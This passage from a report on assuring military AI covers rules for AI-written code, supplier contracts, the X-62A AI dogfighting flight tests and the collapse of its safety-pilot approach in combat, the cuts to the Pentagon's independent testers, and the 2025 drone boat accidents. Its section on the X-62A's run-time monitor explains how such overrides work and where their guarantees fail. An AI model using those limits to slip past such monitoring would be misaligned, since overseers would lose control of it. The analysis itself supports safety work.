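The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines and the CDAO's toolkit focus on the AI product, and much less on the tools that programmers use to build it. JSP 936 has no separate rule for AI-written code either. Its closest provisions require staff to label products that AI helped to make, and advise them to plan how to establish that their development tools work. A module written by AI must pass the same tests as any other, and older British standards for safety software still apply, but JSP 936 itself does not require a person to read the module first.

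The US instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. All other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and testing as code written by people. Reviewers must look for subtle bugs, security holes and copied code that might infringe a licence. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and may put non-public code only into AI tools that the department has approved.

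Developers remain fully accountable for what the AI writes. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that staff could be "on the hook" if things go badly. This gives them a reason to review code carefully but no extra time to do it. Kurt Jarvis, a software chief at the Air Force Sustainment Center, compares AI to a new intern and has not changed the quality checks that code must pass, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. But unlike an intern, AI can write code faster than a supervisor can review it. After approving 200 correct changes from an AI in one day, a reviewer is open to the same automation bias as a Patriot missile operator and may trust the next change without checking it properly.

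Automated tests help only if they are independent of the code. If one AI misunderstands a requirement and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still be wrong. The instruction partly addresses this by requiring review of AI-written tests too.

A bigger gap is that the instruction excludes software funded by research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, a team may be unable to work out which AI wrote which part. Keeping the records from the start of a prototype would take little effort and avoid the problem.

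### Making the rules binding on suppliers

JSP 936 is an order to the ministry's own staff. A company that builds a target recogniser has to follow it only as far as its contract requires. The directive therefore requires staff to make suppliers demonstrate that they have the people, processes and evidence for the job. Suppliers that use other companies' software, including open-source libraries, must also argue convincingly that this software does not undermine confidence in the product.

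A contract for the munition could require the maker to deliver the provenance records, the weights of every version and the regression tests. It could also let the government test the network on its own secret images and withhold payment for any update that makes the network less accurate on any vehicle class. The maker would then lose money if it skipped practices it might otherwise treat as optional.

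Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that states can use procurement to turn principles into obligations. The contract settles what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for failures. They recommend that states write testable requirements before inviting bids, because safeguards are hard to add to a finished design. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies if the military cannot use the AI in line with its ethical principles.

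British and American rules differ on what the buyer should receive. Britain's JSP 936 recommends that those writing contracts consider access to the data, algorithms and models, and make clear who owns the intellectual property in them and in the tests. The US instruction requires enough data and intellectual-property rights for the government to operate, maintain and modify the software over the long term. Without such rights, the government may be unable to retrain a network or investigate its errors if the maker refuses to help. The maker of a commercial model can also use the contract to limit its military uses.

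A contract clause is of little use if the buyer cannot tell whether the supplier has met it. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want states to have their own testers or trusted outside ones. In November 2025 Britain began a trial of an "AI Model Arena", which compares suppliers' models against Ministry of Defence benchmarks. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and list training, skills and technical assurance among the costs to budget for.

  

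Pressure for speed makes these checks easier to drop. Britain now aims to complete digital programmes within three years, and its new procurement model does not specify how the commitments to responsible AI apply. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Sellers reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. Goussac and Boulanin relied on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they speed up procurement. They argue convincingly that contracts can enforce careful development, but do not measure whether contracts have done so.

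### Rules without pass marks

A project could follow every procedure in JSP 936 and still field a recogniser that misidentifies one tractor in five. The directive states that it does not provide a scale of dependability, and many of its duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so two conscientious officers could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" in many respects, because supporting tools are still in development.

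Civilian engineers have the same difficulty. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in discussions about certifying machinery that uses AI struggled to find objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. Ideally, different auditors would always reach the same verdict on a case.

Defenders of the directive can reply that no single pass mark would suit every system. One error in a hundred may be acceptable in software that sorts repair requests but unacceptable in a weapon. JSP 936 requires each project to set performance targets for its own operating conditions and to show, with a degree of confidence that matches the risk, that it meets them. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the project must also consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. The US instruction also requires measurable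 benchmarks for each AI system and proof, before deployment, that the system meets them.

This is a good answer to the demand for one universal number, but it doesn't specify who sets the number or when. A team that has already seen its network score 80% on tractors could set the target at 75%. GAO's ten cases also suggest that some projects will set no relevant requirements unless someone makes them. It would be safer to fix a limit for each vehicle class before training starts, write it into the contract, and have somebody outside the project approve it.

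Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. An enemy could learn from exact figures for a particular weapon which vehicles the weapon tends to miss. A ministry could keep those figures secret but still publish how it sets the limits, who approves them, and how many errors it will tolerate against civilian vehicles.

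## Flight tests of an AI-piloted fighter, the X-62A

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force let neural networks fly one of its fighter jets, first against simulated opponents and then in mock combat with a human pilot. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The test team therefore had to keep the crew safe while flying software that nobody could certify.

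The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. DARPA chose dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighters, because it is fast, unpredictable and dangerous even for skilled pilots. The agency's larger aim was to learn how to test AI in the air.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

ACE grew out of a competition, which its organisers describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Eight teams, ranging from a university research institute to the large defence company Lockheed Martin, built AI controllers for a simulated F-16. In the August 2020 final, a controller from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset, mostly with very accurate gun attacks as the two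 aircraft first met.

The 5–0 score is weaker evidence than it looks. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the contest had unrealistic features, such as perfect information about the state of the fight. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained the winning controller to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. In a simulator, a controller can fly straight at an opponent to get a shot without endangering anyone.

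For the real flights, DARPA used the Test Pilot School's X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A safety pilot on board could switch off the AI. DARPA had planned to use small drones first but went straight to the full-size jet, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). AI controllers from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI (which had bought Heron) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the jet in December 2022. Lockheed Martin supplied the system that passed their commands to the aircraft, and Calspan supported its operation. ACE shared the 12 flights that month with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme whose controllers practised longer-range combat, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot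 fighter jet*.

According to the official totals in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In the dogfights of September 2023, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, as seems likely, they were just over a second from colliding.

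The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told reporters that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. He declined to say who won because the results were classified.

The 21 flights provide only limited evidence that the AI controllers were reliable. The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, and several companies took turns, so the flights tested many different controllers. Even if one unchanged controller had made all 21 flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight. The official figures also count only interventions by pilots and leave out any by the jet's automatic protection system.

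### The order of the tests

The controllers first learned to fight in simulation. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company trained its own by reinforcement learning, running millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents.

The team then checked whether the controllers followed flight safety rules, such as staying within the aircraft's limits and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. It also checked them against combat training rules, including where a pilot may use a weapon and whether the line of fire is clear. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the team had to develop new methods for these checks because formal ways of verifying such AI did not yet exist.

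Shield AI gives some of the thresholds. A fight had to stop if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. To qualify for live flight, a controller had to win more than 90% of the matches it began on the offensive and die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. JSP 936 leaves each British project to set numerical pass marks like these. Shield AI's thresholds are more precise about skill than safety, though, because the company describes its safety goal only as "near-zero" violations.

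In the next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers ran the controller on real aircraft hardware while still simulating the flight. This can expose delays and connection faults that don't appear on a developer's computer. The controller flew the X-62A only after these tests. Its first opponents were simulated, so the jet maneuvered under real forces with no other aircraft nearby to hit.

In the last stage of testing, the AI flew against a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, in which it tried to escape the human pilot, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes. The team left these passes, which were the most dangerous, until it had seen how the AI behaved in the other manoeuvres. After flights, engineers discussed the AI's behaviour with the pilots and revised the software, sometimes in time to fly again within hours.

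### The run-time monitor

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that overrides an AI controller when it is about to leave safe limits. The X-62A's version, a set of "safety trips", dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the recovery can look alarming at first but protects the aircraft very well. Because of the safety trips, the school rated every AI flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

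A monitor must act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose the altitude floor is 10,000 feet and the jet needs 1,500 feet to pull out of a dive. At 11,000 feet it is still above the floor but can no longer avoid going through it, so the monitor has to take over at 11,500 feet or higher. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that break no limit now from the smaller set of safe states, from which the aircraft can stay within its limits indefinitely. One way to find the safe states is to calculate, many times a second, where a fixed recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft if it started immediately.

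Engineers can verify such a monitor because its task is small and they can specify it. They have to show that the calculation predicts the aircraft's path correctly, and that the recovery works from every state in which the monitor might start it. Neither requires them to know why the neural network put the jet into a dive. The proof therefore holds for any controller, and engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining the network. This is how the X-62A team could load a new controller in minutes and fly it the same day. Retraining still invalidates earlier tests of any behavior that the monitor does not limit.

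Similar systems already protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Cutting off the pilot or AI completely can ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. A newer monitor instead blends the two sets of commands, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain:

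command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × recovery command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during a recovery, and *β* sets how sharply the monitor's share of control rises as that margin shrinks. With an invented *β* of 0.005 per foot, the monitor would have less than 1% of control at a margin of 1,000 feet, 61% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

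Singletary and colleagues tested the monitor on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot flew in place of the AI and tried to break the limits. The monitor kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the jet exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor's equations simplified how the jet responds to commands. The jet also bobbed near the altitude limits as control shifted back and forth. The mathematical guarantee applied to a model that treated the jet as a single point flying in still air. A larger safety margin would have prevented the excess g, but determining its size required flying the real jet.

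More fundamentally, a monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can define and the aircraft can measure. An aircraft can measure its altitude, but not whether another aircraft is hostile. A monitor could have saved the British Tornado in 2003 only by correctly identifying it as friendly, which the Patriot system failed to do. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that even with a monitor, some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

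### Where simulation and flight differed

At first, the simulations contained no rule against overloading the airframe. AI controllers consistently beat human pilots in these simulations, but the same manoeuvres might have broken up a real F-16. Training by trial and reward does not teach a controller to avoid what the simulator does not penalise. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

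DARPA said the December 2022 flights revealed further "differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major problems. The agency did not describe the differences. Shield AI gives one example from its early flights, in which the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. The pilots suggested tying the AI's closing speed to its distance from the target. After engineers added this constraint to the training, the AI's next flights were safer and more precise.

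The two faults needed different kinds of test. An engineer could have found the missing structural limit by comparing the simulator with the aircraft's manual. Experienced pilots noticed the aggressive approach because they were sitting in the jet and disliked how it flew. An ACE team member said the AI never violated the training rules during the campaign, so it could apparently follow every written rule and still fly in a way pilots considered unsafe, which a test that only counted violations would have missed.

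### What the dogfights left out

The dogfights of 2023 were one against one, with simulated weapons. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A also did not use real-world sensors, fly in contested environments (where an enemy might jam signals) or face uncooperative opponents. The AI therefore never had to find an enemy who was trying to hide, which may be harder than out-turning one.

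The 2023 flights also had test pilots in the cockpit, who expect new software to fail, while ordinary squadron pilots may watch it less closely after months without a problem. DARPA studied trust by measuring pilots' physical responses in jet trainers while an AI handled the dogfighting. But the X-62A flights cannot show how well a tired crew would supervise the AI in combat.

Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, doubted that close supervision was possible. He said that the AI "wins routinely" because it reacts much faster than a pilot, and that a person who tried to intervene in a fight would lose. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that he rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and that nobody on board touched the controls. The results of the live dogfights remain secret, so outsiders cannot use them to check his claim about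 winning. If he is right about speed, though, the safety pilot is a much weaker safeguard in combat than on a test range, and more depends on the monitor.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is now applying this work to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. One of the first, Anduril's YFQ-44A, began semi-autonomous flight tests in October 2025 (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). These aircraft have no safety pilot to take over after a safety trip, so their automatic backup must be able to keep them flying and eventually land them.

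Tests since then have filled some of the gaps. In April 2026, the X-62A's AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. This is progress from simulated opponents, although finding one training jet is much easier than telling friends from enemies in a crowded sky. In parallel tests that month, the school tried stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

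By July 2026, AI was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use a group of these jets to test several AI controllers together. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of war.

*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 took control of a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026. The following month, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that uncrewed combat aircraft using Shield AI's software had flown in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Four of the aircraft have since joined their largest evaluations so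 far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. A monitor's task is harder when several aircraft are flying, because a turn that takes one jet safely away from the ground may put it in the path of another. Engineers therefore have to check the recovery manoeuvres together as well as one at a time.

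## The Pentagon's independent testers and the 2025 drone boat accidents

The X-62A's engineers and pilots were testing their own research aircraft. When the Pentagon buys a major weapon, US law also requires testers outside the programme to judge it. The most senior of them is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them.

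Congress created the office in 1983, after the Senate backed it by 91 votes to 5. The vote followed scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests, according to a letter to the defence secretary from members of the House and Senate armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, which makes it harder for a programme's managers to hide a bad result.

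The armed services' own test agencies run the operational tests. The director keeps an oversight list, and programmes on it must submit their test plans to the office for approval. For a major weapon, operational testing cannot legally begin until the director approves the plan in writing. The director cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that tests badly, but can make sure Congress hears about it. If a report to Congress is classified, the law also requires an unclassified version.

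### What an AI test plan must contain

The office's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect in December 2024. Under the manual, the Department of Defense requires a test strategy for the whole programme and more detailed plans for particular tests. The strategy must match the amount of testing to the risk and explain how simulation will cover rare or dangerous conditions. It must also explain how testers will judge the human and the machine as a team, and include a plan for monitoring the system in service.

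The detailed plan must explain how the test data relate to the training data and which data are synthetic. It must also state when and how often the developers retrain the model, including during the test. Retraining halfway through a test splits the results between two versions of the model, which leaves fewer trials of each. If the invented loitering munition made 300 dives without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%. If the developers retrained its network after dive 150, the bound for each version would be about 2%.

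Testers score the model on accuracy, precision and recall. They also measure how fast the whole system responds, how much work it can handle and how often it does things nobody asked it to do. To evaluate the test itself, they can calculate how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match conditions where troops will use the system.

The manual also calls for an assessment against the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, two of which are "traceable" and "equitable". Testers cannot measure these qualities directly, so CNAS recommended in 2025 that policy offices and engineers translate them into performance figures. For example, "traceable" might become a requirement that investigators can reconstruct 99 of every 100 engagements from the logs.

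The programme manager specifies which changes require new tests, and might demand them after every retraining or only after a change of camera. The manual gives new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to measure performance again, and requires testers to help detect data drift, a gradual change in what the system encounters. Like Britain's JSP 936, it sets no numbers, so much depends on whether the office that approves the strategy has the staff to question it.

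Because the manual leaves out reinforcement learning, a programme that bought Shield AI's dogfighting controllers would find no approved procedure here for testing them.

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, issues its own guidance on testing models and works with the testers on common tools. In February 2024 it began a pilot with the company Scale AI to build a framework for testing models meant for defence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

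### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year and ended the office's contractor support within a week.

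Counts of the office's earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94. The lawmakers' letter cites a GAO audit for a figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, but the breakdown by subject in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. The same breakdown shows 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Cyber testing was by then back to nine of its ten posts, but land warfare had only five of its former 19.

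The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but there were still almost six programmes for each civilian post in mid-2025, up from three before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they lacked access to the central store of test data, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, ran it.

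GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Officials cannot decide to accept a weakness, or tell commanders to work around it, if nobody has recorded it.

The law does not explicitly give the office authority over the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes, and this gap predates the cuts. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list, and GAO reported concerns that the services might be using the route to avoid operational tests. Fast routes suit drones and software, which change quickly, so the gap probably matters more for AI than for warships.

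Within weeks of the cuts, House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain them, as Bertuca reported in *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (2025). In a joint statement accompanying the 2026 spending bill, the House and Senate raised concerns about the lost staff and asked for a report on the effects within 60 days of the bill becoming law. ArcaMax notes that the statement was not legally binding. The office had not delivered the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

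Congress also kept most of the money. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for the operational testing account in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, so very little of the promised saving had been made. The defence authorisation act for 2026 then required the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In April 2026 the department requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds.

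Congress had not settled the matter by August. Three of the four committees that handle defence spending had produced their versions of the 2027 budget, all in line with the administration's total of $1.1 trillion, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). Congress could keep to that total whether or not it restored $224 million for testing. A separate Senate bill would give the office new duties.

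By 31 July 2026 the department had taken all the unclassified annual reports off the office's website. The lawmakers asked for the reports to be put back, and for the studies behind the cuts.

### Two accidents with drone boats

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents while testing autonomous boats. It wants swarms of these boats that could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Reuters reconstructed the accidents from videos and accounts from a dozen people familiar with the programme.

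In the first accident, a crewed support boat was towing an autonomous vessel made by BlackSea Technologies. The vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention.

The second accident happened a few weeks later, in July, off California, at a Navy event meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, including BlackSea's and its rival Saronic's. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Video of the collision shows the moving boat hitting a wave and riding up, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

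A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. L3Harris, a large defence company, supplied some of the autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company told Reuters that it stood behind the product's safety.

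It is much less clear what the Navy changed. It declined to comment on the accidents. After a series of setbacks, the Navy unit that buys the boats came under review and could be restructured or closed. The Navy had already dismissed the unit's admiral after an inspector general upheld a complaint against him. These steps concern contracts and management. Reuters reported no software repair or new towing rule, and other makers of drone boats can learn little from the accidents because the Navy hasn't discussed them. After the Tornado shootdown, by comparison, the Ministry of Defence published a summary of the causes and said what it was changing.

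In April 2025, the same Navy unit had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats, calling it "a major step forward". Even an honest demonstration can provide little evidence of safety, because the people running it choose conditions in which they expect success. BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month at the time, so a fault that testers found late could already be in many of them.

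### Which tests should have caught the faults

Nobody outside the programme knows exactly what went wrong in the code, but the general description suggests where testers could have found each kind of fault at the lowest cost.

| Fault | Earliest suitable test | What the testers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or delayed messages between the boat and its autonomy software | Maker's tests with the real hardware and a simulated sea | Drop and delay messages, and check that the boat goes to a safe state |
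| Engine power during a tow | Developmental test at the pier | Send throttle commands in towing mode, and check that the engine ignores them |
| Failure to avoid a stalled boat | Simulation, then developmental test at sea | Put a soft, motionless target in the boat's path |
| Mistakes in towing or restarting a boat | Operational test with ordinary sailors | Stage breakdowns without warning, and record missed steps |

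The first test needs parts from more than one company. A boat can pass its maker's tests and the autonomy software can pass its own, but they can still fail when connected. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system.

A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. If it takes five seconds to register that the boat ahead has stopped, it travels about 77 metres before it starts to slow down or turn. A run-time monitor like the X-62A's could enforce a minimum distance, but the monitor would need its own way of detecting obstacles, because a boat whose software has stalled may not report its position.

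The Pentagon told Reuters that the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach" between operators and industry. This defense is partly reasonable. A collision between two empty boats is far better in a test than in a war, and engineers who never see a failure are probably not testing hard enough. The towing accident is harder to excuse because it put a person in the water, and an afternoon at a pier would have been enough to check that the engine could not engage under tow.

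It also complicates CNAS's recommendation that the Pentagon revise its test safety rules for uncrewed systems, partly to make testing more efficient. CNAS's reason is that failures of uncrewed systems endanger people differently from failures of crewed aircraft. That is reasonable for a drone flying alone over a desert, but people tow, refuel and repair uncrewed boats, and rules written for an empty vessel could overlook them.

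### The argument over speed

The best argument for faster fielding is that people also die because of delays. A base waiting for an approved counter-drone weapon goes without its protection. Software also ages quickly, so a model that spends two years in testing may be obsolete when it arrives, or the enemy may have changed tactics.

Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026, after repeated unauthorised drone flights over US bases. He told the officials who approve such weapons to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). A joint task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions for safety reviews. He also ordered a single approval process for connecting systems to military networks, to cut the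 wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests.

Under the corrected counter-drone guidance of 5 November, officials were to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The correction also changed how legal reviews reach the department's lawyers.

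Sharing hazard assessments seems like an improvement, since a second base need not repeat the first one's work. Counting delay as a risk can also be right. Suppose a new weapon would stop ten drones a month and a proper test takes two months. Waiting for the test lets 20 drones through. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance of a fault that would halve the weapon's performance for a year before anyone noticed. The fault would let 60 drones through, so skipping the test lets through 12 on average. With these invented numbers, fielding the weapon first and testing it in use is better.

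The calculation changes if the fault could make the weapon fire at a friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003. This is the main fault to worry about with counter-drone weapons on home bases, because they operate near ordinary air traffic, and a count of stopped drones doesn't measure it. An official who must report every refusal as a risk also has a personal reason to approve, so the same record should show the risk taken with each approval.

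GAO argues that testing and speed are compatible. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for bringing testers in earlier and testing in repeated short rounds, as successful companies do. According to GAO, the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The lawmakers' letter states that the department had not addressed any of them by August 2026. CNAS likewise argues that errors are cheapest to correct early in development. If both are right, much of the delay blamed on testing comes from testers arriving late and finding faults in a finished design, a problem that having fewer testers would not solve.

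### Shared tools, benchmarks and a test range

CNAS found that testers also need common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme and contractor doesn't build its own. These could include shared models of enemy forces and the environment. CNAS also proposed using systems' characteristics, such as sensitivity to training data, to identify which ones need extra attention, since a supplier's description may be too vague or too broad.

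For live testing, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central register of test sites across the country, including university and commercial ones, and a set of regional test hubs. This could shorten the wait for a test range, but people would still be needed to evaluate the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo focuses on benchmarks, which are shared tasks and scores for comparing models. It would require suppliers to take part in benchmarking before the Pentagon awards a contract. The CDAO would keep a central collection of benchmarks and results, and the military would repeat the tests after fielding to catch models that were getting worse. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, and the memo recommends that the Pentagon study this. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, far less than the $224 million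 that the 2027 request would take from operational testing.

The memo also calls for scoring people and AI working together. It cites CNAS's account of DARPA's dogfighting programme, in which expert pilots often overrode the AI too early because its tactics were unfamiliar. This fits poorly with DARPA's statements that the safety pilots did not need to take control in the live flights, though the early overrides may have happened in other parts of the programme. Either way, a benchmark that scores only the model cannot show whether its users trust it too much or too little.

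The proposal would have to manage two weaknesses of benchmarks. Suppliers could tune their models to known tasks, so the Pentagon would need to keep some tasks secret, as it does with its independent test data. A high score for the drone boats' autonomy software alone would also have been falsely reassuring, because the boats apparently failed at the connection between systems.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered more standard testing across the military and the intelligence agencies. Section 4(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for computing facilities. The plan should include an AI test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money. Section 5(f) gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days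 to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. White House officials review the methods before any publication.

The order defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which for the hypothetical munition would mean testing over snow as well as farmland. Another of its goals is to make the newest commercial models available "without delay". Standard test methods could help with that, because each agency would not have to invent its own.

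The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, which include skilled people and independent evaluation. NSPM-11 assigns no role to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The intelligence agencies know a great deal about securing AI against attack, but the director's office and the services' test agencies have more experience testing whether a tired sailor can tow a drone boat safely.

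## Legal review of weapons that learn

Testers can measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong object, and lawyers then have to decide whether a state may use a weapon with that error rate. The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of war to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", it must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Because a weapon can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, the reviewer has to identify the settings in which its use would be unlawful.

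### Who must review weapons, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, according to the lawyer Russell Buchan in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). The United States is not a party, but it set up formal weapons reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and continues them as a matter of policy. It denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel is not a party either, and it reviews its weapons but does not call this a customary duty.

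The Red Cross disagrees with the American view. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), its standard handbook for reviewers, argues that every state has a duty to review its weapons, because no state may use illegal weapons and each must therefore find out which of its own are illegal. Buchan agrees in part. He thinks customary law requires a state to check a weapon before it enters service, but only against the law of armed conflict, and not while the weapon is still under study. The timing matters for a weapon that learns, because a state that waits until the end may discover a legal problem after it has collected the training data and chosen the sensors.

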